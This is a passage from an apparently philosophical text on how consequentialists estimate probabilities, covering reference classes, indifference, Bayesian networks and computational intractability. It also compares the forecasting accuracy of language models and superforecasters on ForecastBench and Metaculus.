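The 200 is little more than a guess, but the trial remains better as long as the loss from a nationwide surprise would be more than 105. She can often make such a comparison without knowing what the surprise would be. The comparison is harder when a surprise could as easily be good as bad. In *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, Steele and Stefánsson (2022) treat life-changing choices as ones in which a person expects to discover outcomes she cannot yet conceive of.

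### Frequencies and reference classes

Once the agent has listed the outcomes, the most natural source of a first probability is a record of how often similar things have happened. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically don't calculate a new dam's probability of failure.

An engineer about to fill a reservoir could simply use 1 in 300. But her dam belongs to many groups of dams, or *reference classes*, and each has its own failure rate. Suppose the records look like this:

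| Reference class | Dams | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new dams | 3,000 | 10 | 0.33% |
| New dams on fissured rock | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| New dams on fissured rock with the same sealing as hers | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Filling the reservoir slowly would lose 1 unit and prevent a loss of 100 from a failure, so it is worth doing if the probability of failure is above 1%. The failure rate is below 1% across all dams but well above 1% for dams on fissured rock. None of the six dams most like hers has failed, but six dams with a 5% failure rate would all survive about 74% of the time, so their record is very weak evidence about her risk.

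The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Following this advice, she would probably choose the 60 dams on fissured rock and so fill the reservoir slowly. But she would still have to decide how many dams are enough for reliable statistics, and she can't tell from the records whether the sealing matters more than the rock, so she also needs some understanding of why dams fail.

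People who have no records estimate probabilities from the cases they remember, which are a biased sample. When Slovic and his colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate deaths from 41 causes, the respondents judged that accidents killed as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many. Two American newspapers had printed more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease. The researchers note that newspapers may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them. Either way, a reader who estimates a frequency by counting the cases she has come across will get it wrong.

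For some events it is hard to find any reference class. Frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies in repeated trials, deny that the probability calculus applies to unique events. But in the studies reported in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, ordinary people readily gave numbers for events such as Greece being forced out of the European Union within ten years, and they broadly agreed about which events were more likely.

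But they made a systematic error when judging how likely two events were to both happen, tending to choose a figure between the probabilities of the two events. Someone who gives one event 60% and another 20% might give 40% to both happening, when the probability of both can't be more than 20%. If she paid 40p for a ticket that pays £1 when both events happen, and sold for 20p a ticket that pays £1 when the less likely one happens, she would lose at least 20p whatever the result. This error matters for consequentialists because nearly every outcome they care about is a combination of events.

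### Causal models

An agent can also estimate an outcome's probability by working out how it would come about, instead of counting similar cases. A fault tree shows the ways the outcome could happen, and it yields a probability if each branch has one. Engineers have drawn a fault tree for the escape of radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. Groundwater might carry the waste out after an earth movement or a drilling accident, or a volcano or meteorite might throw it out directly. Such mines have no long record, but geologists can estimate how often volcanoes erupt.

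The probability that several parts fail together depends on how they are connected. Suppose a reactor has five emergency cooling systems, each with a 1% probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail together is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. But at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the designers had not kept the electrical cables apart. If the probability of such a fire is only one in 10,000, the true risk is a million times the calculated one, and more precise figures for the separate systems would not correct the error.

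Causal models therefore replace one hard probability with several easier ones and an assumption about how they fit together. They also inherit the difficulties of making a list, since engineers can only model the routes to failure they have thought of. (Large models are expensive to compute as well.)

### The principle of indifference

Sometimes an agent has neither records nor a causal model. Under the *principle of indifference*, she should give equal probabilities to possibilities if she has no more reason to expect one than another. Jill can use it with some confidence, because she knows the same things about drug B as about drug C.

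The principle is less helpful when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and that is all anyone knows. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre?

If equal ranges of side length are equally likely, the answer is 1/2, because half of the range from 0 to 1 lies below 1/2. But we could equally describe the factory as making cubes with volumes of up to 1 cubic metre. A cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of (1/2)³ = 1/8, so if equal ranges of volume are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. Using the area of a face gives a third answer, 1/4, even though the event and the agent's ignorance are the same in all three cases.

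A packer can use a small box, worth 100 if the cube fits and nothing if it doesn't, or a large box, worth 30 whatever happens. The small box fits cubes with sides up to half a metre. Its expected utility is 50 by the side-length calculation, so she should choose it, but 12.5 by the volume calculation, in which case she should choose the large box.

Someone who knew how the factory worked could break the tie. If a worker sets a dial for the length of the side, perhaps length is the natural choice. But that choice relies on causal knowledge, which the case was supposed to exclude.

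A more mathematical reply is to look for a distribution that gives the same answer under every description. One candidate makes a side between 1/4 and 1/2 as probable as one between 1/2 and 1, and so on for each further halving. Cubing a length triples its logarithm, so this distribution gives the same probabilities for sides as for the corresponding volumes. But there are infinitely many halvings between 1 and 0, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to 1. The packer can avoid this problem by assuming a smallest cube, but the answer then depends on her assumption. It is about 0.85 if the smallest side is a centimetre and 0.90 if it is a millimetre.

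The cube factory shows that ignorance alone does not determine a probability. It does not refute the use of indifference for Jill's drugs, where there are two bottles and no other sensible way to count the possibilities. But it is awkward for consequentialists who treat the unknown remote effects of an act as equally likely to be good or bad.

### Whether evidence makes the starting point harmless

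A *prior probability* is the probability an agent assigns to something before taking some evidence into account. Bayesians often reply to the cube factory example that the choice of prior doesn't matter much, because evidence will bring the probabilities of people with different priors closer together.

Suppose one person starts with a probability of 1/2 that a cube is small, meaning its side is at most half a metre, and another starts with 1/8. Workers who have seen the cube report on it independently. Each is three times as likely to call it small if it is small as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each report that the cube is small multiplies the odds that it is small by three. After two such reports, the first person's odds have gone from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1, and the second person's from 1:7 to 3:7 to 9:7.

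| Reports of "small" | Starting from 1/2 | Starting from 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 56% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

After six reports the two people agree closely enough for most purposes, and after only two, the packer would use the small box with either prior. So the reply is right when there is plenty of evidence, provided both people initially gave the truth some probability above zero and agree about how strongly each report counts. The reports can't raise the probability of a possibility that neither person has thought of.

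The disagreement also lasts longer than it appears to in the table. After six reports, one person thinks there is a 0.14% chance that the cube is large and the other thinks there is a 0.95% chance, so their odds still differ by a factor of seven, as they did at the start. They can ignore this difference if a large cube would merely waste a box, but they may not be able to if it would jam a machine and kill someone.

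The engineer with the dam has much less evidence. Suppose one colleague bases his prior on the record of all dams and gives it the weight of 300 dams with one failure. Another assumes no prior knowledge and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Both then update on the six similar dams that survived. The first colleague's estimate is 1/306, or 0.33%, and the second's is 1/8, or 12.5%, so they disagree about whether to fill the reservoir slowly. With 6,000 similar dams and 120 failures, their estimates would be 1.9% and 2.0%, and they would both fill it slowly. But the engineer has to decide with evidence from only six similar dams, before any more are built.

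## The cost of computing probabilities, for minds and machines

An agent with plenty of evidence still has to calculate what that evidence implies. Computers calculate faster and more accurately than people, so some writers on machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave ethically, think consequentialism suits machines particularly well. Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, argues that a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than people ever could. Others think consequentialism is an unusually difficult theory to give a machine because it requires so much knowledge of the world.

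### What Jeremy calculated

Della Foresta's evidence is the work of Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, who wrote a utilitarian advice program called Jeremy, after Jeremy Bentham. Their paper *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) explains how it works. The user enters each action and the name of each person it affects. For each person, she chooses one of five descriptions of how the action would make that person feel, from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable", and says whether the feeling is very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. Jeremy converts the feelings into 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies each feeling's value by its likelihood, adds up the products for each action and displays the action with the highest total.

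So the user supplies the options, the people, the utilities and the probabilities, and Jeremy only does the arithmetic. The probabilities are also very coarse. The organiser of the charity event needed to know whether the chance of dry weather was 20% or 25%, but she would probably describe both as "not very likely", and Jeremy would use 0.2 for both. If an engineer described a 1 in 300 chance of a dam failing as "not very likely", Jeremy would use a probability 60 times too high.

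As its makers describe it, Jeremy takes one feeling and one likelihood for each person affected by an action. This is a problem for Jill because drug B could either cure John or kill him. Suppose she enters partial relief from drug A as somewhat pleasurable and very likely, for a score of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If she enters only the cure for drug B, as very pleasurable and somewhat likely, B scores 2 × 0.5 = 1, and Jeremy recommends B despite its 50% chance of killing John. She could enter John twice, once as cured and once as dead, which would lower B's score to 0, but she would have to notice the problem herself.

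Anderson and colleagues are more cautious than Della Foresta. They say that an ideal version of Jeremy might have an advantage over a person, because programmers could make it do the arithmetic strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. Their conclusion is that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can if they have the same data. They regard getting the data as a problem for artificial intelligence in general, and one reason they chose to build advisers first was that an adviser can ask its user. Even the impartiality depends on the user, since Jeremy weighs equally only the people she remembers to list. (They later moved on to systems with several competing duties, because they thought utilitarianism could permit killing one person to save five.)

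A modern version of Jeremy could have a current language model estimate the likelihoods instead of asking the user for them. The quality of its advice would then be limited by the accuracy of the model's forecasts.

### What a consequentialist machine would need to know

For *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) wrote a program that tests whether everyone could act on a given principle without defeating its purpose, which is one version of Immanuel Kant's moral rule. The program represents an action the same way whether it affects one person or a million. Singh contrasts this with a consequentialist program, which needs information about the world before and after the action, and needs more time and memory as the number of people affected increases.

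Singh claims only that consequentialism needs far more of this knowledge, not that nobody could give it to a machine. The Kantian program needs some too. Its proof that lying is wrong uses the assumption that if everybody told a certain lie, nobody would believe it. That assumption is a prediction, and Singh supplied it, just as Jeremy's users supplied their likelihoods. Singh also accepts that turning a real situation into a principle the program can test is an unsolved problem.

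*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and found similar difficulties with consequentialist ones. A machine may not be able to identify all the consequences beforehand, and some of the outcomes it attributes to an act might have happened anyway. Computing utility can also take so long that the machine has to use an approximation, and someone then has to check that the approximation gives the right answer.

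Della Foresta replies to the objection that a consequentialist machine would have to be almost omniscient. He thinks critics exaggerate how much information is morally relevant, and he wants a machine that is at least as good as a person, who is even further from omniscience. This is a fair reply if the question is whether to let a machine or a person decide. He acknowledges that real decisions would involve probability, but his reply doesn't explain where the machine would get its probabilities. In his example, a car with five occupants is about to crash, and another with one occupant can drive off the road to make room for it. He gives the number of people harmed under each option, and the cars choose the option that harms the fewest. They must already have worked out that braking would start a chain of collisions.

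Both Della Foresta and Anderson and colleagues mostly discuss arithmetic on data the machine already has, while Singh and Tolmeijer and colleagues focus more on how it would get the data. Between getting the data and doing the arithmetic, an agent has to use what she knows to work out how probable each outcome is and which plan is best. Computer scientists have studied how much calculation this takes.

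### Searching through plans

Anderson and colleagues want an ideal program to consider every possible action. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, shows how much work this can take even for an agent who has no need to predict anything. He imagines that she can consult an oracle, which tells her immediately how good the results of any plan would be. If she will perform only one of *n* actions, she has to ask *n* questions. If she can combine actions, she has to ask about the combinations as well:

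| Actions available | One action | Up to two, order matters | Any number, order ignored | Any number, order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 1,073,741,823 | about 7.2 × 10³² |

Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n* or *n*². Such a method runs in *polynomial time*. In the last two columns, the number of questions grows exponentially or faster. A faster machine answers each question sooner but doesn't reduce the number of questions. An agent that checked a billion plans a second, ignoring the order of actions, could check all the combinations of 30 actions in about a second, but would need 13 days for 50 actions and about 37 years for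 60.

The numbers are this high only because the value of a combination may be unrelated to the values of its parts. Stenseke's example is a salad bar where sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are each delicious but disgusting together. If the values added up, a diner could consider each ingredient once and take everything she liked. Most real plans fall between these two cases, with a few actions that interfere with each other and many that don't.

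### Bayesian networks

Real agents have no oracle, so they need probabilities. The most complete way to store them is a *joint probability distribution*, a table that gives the probability of every combination of facts. Thirty yes/no facts have 2³⁰ combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, which leaves 2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823 numbers to find.

In the 1980s Judea Pearl and other computer scientists developed *Bayesian networks*, which usually need far fewer numbers. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. Each variable has a small table of its probabilities given its parents. To get the probability of a complete combination of facts, the agent multiplies one number from each table:

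P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

If no variable has more than three parents, each table needs at most 2³ = 8 numbers, so thirty variables need at most 240.

Suppose Jill prescribes drug A and John has a fever the next day. He may be reacting to the drug, which 10% of patients do, or he may have a cold, which 30% of people have at this time of year. Neither makes the other more likely. The network has an arrow from each of these to fever, and a table for fever:

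| | Cold | No cold |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the drug | 90% | 60% |
| No reaction | 20% | 5% |

The probability that a patient has both a reaction and a fever is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.069. The probability of a fever without a reaction is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0855. Given the fever, the probability that John is reacting to the drug is 0.069 / (0.069 + 0.0855), or about 45%. If Jill then learns that he has a cold, it falls to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.054), or 33%. A cold has no effect on whether he reacts to the drug, but it could also explain the fever. If Jill's policy is to stop the drug when a reaction is more than 40% likely, she would stop it before learning about the cold but continue it afterward.

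A network needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow represents the assumption that one thing does not directly influence another. A network that treated the five cooling systems at Browns Ferry as independent would have left out the arrows from a cable fire to each system.

### Why inference is hard

*Inference* means calculating a probability from a network, given what the agent has observed. The obvious method is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which a given fact is true. For one fact in a network of thirty, this means adding 2²⁹ = 536,870,912 products. Better methods rearrange the sum and often make it far shorter. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is *NP-hard*, so probably no method is quick for every network.

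Cooper's proof shows that a famous logic problem, deciding whether a list of conditions can all be met at once, can be turned into a problem of inference. Suppose thirty volunteers each toss a fair coin to decide whether to join an expedition. The organiser has a long list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home", and the expedition goes ahead only if the tosses satisfy them all. The probability that it goes ahead is the number of combinations that satisfy every condition, divided by 2³⁰, so it is above zero exactly when at least one such combination exists. Anyone who could calculate probabilities quickly in every network could therefore also solve the logic problem quickly.

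Computer scientists call that the *satisfiability problem*. Checking a proposed list of who comes against the conditions is easy, but finding a list that meets them all can be very hard. The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it. Limiting each variable to three parents doesn't help, because each condition depends on only three volunteers and the organiser can check the conditions one at a time.

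Jill doesn't need an exact answer, and sometimes she can get an approximate one easily. Suppose she wants to know how likely a fever is before John has taken anything. A computer can simulate 10,000 patients by drawing each variable at random with the right probability. The share of simulated patients with a fever will be within about one percentage point of the true probability 95% of the time, however many variables the network contains.

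Estimating a probability becomes harder when she has observed something and wants to know what caused it. The simplest method is to discard every simulated patient who does not match John. If his combination of symptoms occurs in one patient in a million, a simulation of 10,000 patients will probably contain nobody like him. Better sampling methods exist, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that none can be expected to work efficiently in every case. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 50 percentage points, and they showed that guaranteeing any smaller fixed margin, for every network and every set of observations, is NP-hard.

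Simulation is also poor at finding rare outcomes. A one-in-a-million disaster will probably never appear in 10,000 simulated futures, so the agent will estimate its probability as zero. The error in the probability is tiny, but the resulting estimate of expected utility may be badly wrong if the disaster is severe enough.

Many networks are nevertheless easy to use. A method developed by Pearl takes time roughly in proportion to the size of the tables when there is only one path between any two variables, as in Jill's network. Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a more general method in 1988, which groups the variables into overlapping clusters. The time it takes doubles with each yes/no variable added to the largest cluster, but grows only in proportion to the number of clusters. A thousand clusters of ten such variables would take about 1,000 × 2¹⁰ steps, or about a million,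 which a computer can do almost instantly. Dagum and Luby themselves showed in 1997 that good approximations are feasible if there are only a few observations and none of the probabilities in the tables is extremely close to 0 or 1.

### An ideal prior that nobody can compute

Inference also needs prior probabilities. The engineer and her colleagues disagreed about the dam because they started with different priors, and it would help if there were a single correct prior for everyone. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal prior for any data written as a string of 0s and 1s. The string's prior probability is a sum over all the programs that make a particular general-purpose computer print output beginning with that string. A program *L* digits long adds 2 to the power −*L*, so a ten-digit program adds 1/1,024 and a twenty-digit one about a millionth. Strings that a short program can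 print therefore get a higher probability, which makes precise the idea that simpler explanations are more likely.

If the data come from a random process that a computer could simulate, predictions made with this prior almost certainly approach the correct probabilities as the data accumulate. But unlike probabilities in the networks, the prior can't be calculated exactly even with unlimited time. Finding the sum requires knowing which programs eventually print the string, including any that have run for years without printing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same reasoning applies to whether it will ever print the string. A computer can bring its total closer to the right value by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close the total is.

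Solomonoff's prior also depends on the choice of computer, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. As with other priors, the choice matters mainly when data are scarce.

### Ordinary decisions

Cooper's theorem concerns the worst case, not how often a real agent meets one. Jill can quickly work through her network by hand. Stenseke points out that intractability hardly matters if the problem is certain to stay small, and that a problem can be hard in general but easy in the form it usually takes. A tractable problem can also be hard in practice, since a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial.

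Stenseke nevertheless concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. I think this is right if a perfect machine has to find the best act quickly in every possible problem. A machine could fall short of that and still find the best act in nearly every problem it meets. Stenseke replies that people who would settle for less must say how close to the best is close enough, since an approximate method might find an act worth 50 when the best is worth 100. A consequentialist can answer that calculating takes time and effort, so an agent who stops early may do more good, though she would have to estimate the value of that time and effort too.

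The theorems matter more when everything affects everything else, as when a government changes its tax system. Economists can usually make such a problem manageable by leaving out variables or arrows. They then compute an exact answer for one of Savage's small worlds, but that answer may be wrong for the real world.

Consequentialists who define right acts by evidential probability face another difficulty. Suppose Jill's evidence implies that drug B is 97% likely to be the cure, but only through a network that would take her a century to work through. That is above the 95% she needs, so on this view B is the right choice. But she can't use that probability, just as she can't use the fact that B will cure John, so Jackson's objection to actual results applies here too. A consequentialist could say instead that the relevant probability is the one Jill could work out in the time available. Then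 a physician and a computer with the same evidence might have different duties, because the computer is faster.

### Where people and machines differ

The theorems apply to brains as well as computers if brains are computing devices of the usual kind. Computer scientists widely accept the *invariance thesis*, which holds that if one reasonable kind of computer can solve a problem in polynomial time, so can any other. Stenseke applies the thesis to neural networks and parallel computers, but leaves open whether future machines, such as quantum computers, will be an exception. He is more cautious about applying these results to human moral thinking. If the thesis holds for brains, a person who quickly makes a good decision in a complicated situation must be solving an easier problem or using an approximation.

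Speed still helps a lot with problems that are already manageable. In Della Foresta's crash, only a computer could compare the options in the few seconds available. With exhaustive search, a machine a million times faster than a person can handle only about 20 more yes/no variables in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. In a simulation, it can run a million times as many cases, which makes the typical error a thousand times smaller.

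Machines can also store far more probabilities than people can. Few people could keep 240 probabilities in their heads, but an ordinary laptop can store the full table for thirty variables, which has about a billion numbers. The full table for sixty variables would have about a billion times as many, too many for any computer's working memory.

Someone still has to estimate the probabilities, which can take many records. Suppose a hospital wants at least 100 cases of each combination of symptoms in a table, and the rarest combination occurs in one patient in 1,000. It will need records of about 100,000 patients. A computer can process them all, while a physician may not see that many patients in her career. But the computer has this advantage only if the records exist. It has the same six dams to learn from as the engineer, although it may find other relevant records that she has missed.

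Records can also mislead an agent about what would happen if she acted. Suppose physicians give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. Patients who take it may then die more often than those who don't, even if it saves lives. A consequentialist needs to know how likely a patient is to survive *if she gives him the drug*, which is different from how often past recipients survived. She could find out by giving the drug to patients chosen at random and comparing them with the rest.

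People learn a lot about causes by acting and observing the results. Stenseke counts the ability to perceive and act among an agent's resources, along with time and memory, and cites experiments in which children as young as eight months reasoned about cause and effect. A program that has only processed records has to rely on what other agents happened to do. Machines that act can also learn by trial and error, so this difference depends on how people build and use them. But errors made while learning this way have real consequences, so an engineer should not fill a reservoir just to find out whether the dam will hold.

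## How accurately people and machines forecast

An engineer can test her judgement of dams without risking one. She can forecast what will happen to reservoirs that other people are filling, write down a probability each time, and compare her probabilities with the results. Meteorologists and psychologists have made such comparisons for decades, and AI researchers now make them for forecasts made by machines.

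### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, but a single forecast can be scored with the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average these scores over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

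Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they think. Suppose someone believes that rain is 80% likely. If she says 0.8, she can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she says 1 in order to sound decisive, she can expect 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. In general, if the right probability is *p* and she says *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

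The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the event, which she can't reduce without better evidence. The second is the square of her error.

A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster, who says 80% on a third of days and 5% on the rest, is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.085. Only the second could warn the organiser of the charity event to move indoors on a particular day.

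Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score close to 0 on whether the sun will rise, so a comparison between two forecasters is fair only if they answer the same questions or somebody adjusts the scores for difficulty.

### Weather forecasters, doctors and political experts

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published the classic study of weather forecasters in 1977. They examined several years of rain forecasts from Chicago and found that, at nearly every probability, it had rained about as often as the forecasters said it would.

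Doctors did much worse in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead. They estimated the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients who had come in with a cough, and X-rays then showed who had it. When the doctors put the probability near 90%, fewer than one patient in five had pneumonia. Caution may explain some of the overestimate, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. But a doctor who raises the probability because the illness is serious, and then multiplies it by a utility that also reflects the seriousness, counts the seriousness twice.

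The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked the forecasts of 284 political and economic experts for about two decades. Events they called impossible happened roughly 15% of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Simple statistical extrapolation was more accurate than the experts.

Weather forecasters have several advantages over doctors and political experts. They make the same kind of forecast every day, find out the next day whether it rained, and start from good records and computer models. A doctor may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home, and an expert on the Soviet Union could forecast its collapse only once.

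### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some to training in probability and some to work in groups. Training and group work both improved accuracy. At the end of each year the project picked the best 2% of its forecasters, called them *superforecasters* and put them in teams with each other.

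In a group of thousands, some people will do well by luck. Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, far more than would be expected from luck alone. Brier's original formula gives scores twice as large as those above. On that scale, the first superforecasters averaged 0.25 in their first year and everyone else averaged 0.37. The project used those results to choose the superforecasters, so this gap overstates their advantage, but it grew in later years, when they answered new questions.

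According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But consequentialists often need to know about effects much more than 300 days away.

### A tournament about the end of the century

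The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, tried longer-range questions in the *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* of 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, many of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They first forecast alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams, with rewards for persuasive reasoning.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
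|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |

The experts' figures for AI come from the AI specialists. Months of argument between two groups of capable people hardly narrowed their differences. Their estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of six after they had heard each other's reasons, and nobody can settle the question by waiting in time to use the answer.

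The participants had also answered questions about the next few years, and in September 2025 the institute published results for the 38 that had resolved. It found no significant difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the experts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. Both groups had also expected some climate technologies to advance faster than they did.

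These results give little help in deciding whom to trust about extinction, because people who were accurate about the near future were neither more nor less worried about the distant future than people who were inaccurate. The 38 questions, several of them about AI benchmarks that tend to rise together, may also have been too few to reveal a moderate difference in skill.

### How ForecastBench works

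The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters. Its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from templates using series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. The institute averages the scores for the two halves.

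Superforecasters and current models have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. For a market question in the main competition, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, the market scored 0.16. A forecaster who gave 70% scored 0.09, or −0.07 after the adjustment, and the negative number means that she beat the market.

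Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that in January 2026 superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017. If the superforecasters' probabilities had been exactly right, this gap would mean that the AI systems' typical error was about 13 percentage points, since 0.13² is about 0.017. They equated the gap with about a year of progress in language models and projected that it would close in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

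The Forecasting Research Institute announced that the gap had probably closed in July. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score. Cassi's system searches for news, asks several language models for forecasts and has another model combine them. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. A test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41, which means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would be quite likely if they were equal. This does not establish that they are equal, because a test with too few questions would give the same kind of result even if their accuracy differed.

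### Objections to the claim of parity

Much of the criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' services. It has a financial interest in the question, but its objections deserve an answer on their merits.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute is comparing improving machines with a snapshot of people from July 2024. The snapshot's age is a problem only because the questions have changed since then, and the institute concedes that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and did not update their forecasts, whereas they normally do better by collaborating and updating. ForecastBench may therefore show that machines match superforecasters working quickly by themselves, which is a lower standard than matching a team of them.

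A good score on the market questions is also hard to interpret, because every forecaster is given a price from ten days before the deadline and can do respectably by copying it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The superforecasters saw prices too, so copying doesn't by itself favour the machines.

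In *The Copier Line*, a forum author writing as Dominus (2026) estimated how much the prices contribute. ForecastBench converts its scores to an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. On market questions, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the price on the due date, which is more accurate than the older price in the questions. Even so, most entries got most of their apparent skill from the market.

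Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, found much the same with 400 past questions from ForecastBench. He compared five AI systems with a rule that used no language model, only the market price or, for dataset questions, the usual frequency of such events. Only his own system beat the rule by a significant margin overall, and no system did so on market questions alone. He tested versions of the systems from before the July announcement, and newer ones may do better.

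If enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the superforecasters by chance, as a participant in one of the institute's surveys points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Before correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that two entries, Cassi's system and the median superforecaster, seemed to beat the market, which is about as many as chance alone would be expected to produce. Dominus replies that other people had already singled out both, so the search through 527 entries did not select them. This is a good defence of the superforecasters, who entered once, but it is weaker for Cassi, because the institute had singled it out for being at the top of the same leaderboard.

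### Fresh questions and living opponents

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a tournament that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

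Its scores use the logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened. If the Pros gave the true answer to a yes/no question 70%, a score of −20 for the bots means roughly that they gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 means roughly that they gave it 69%.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
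| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (*p* = 0.935) |

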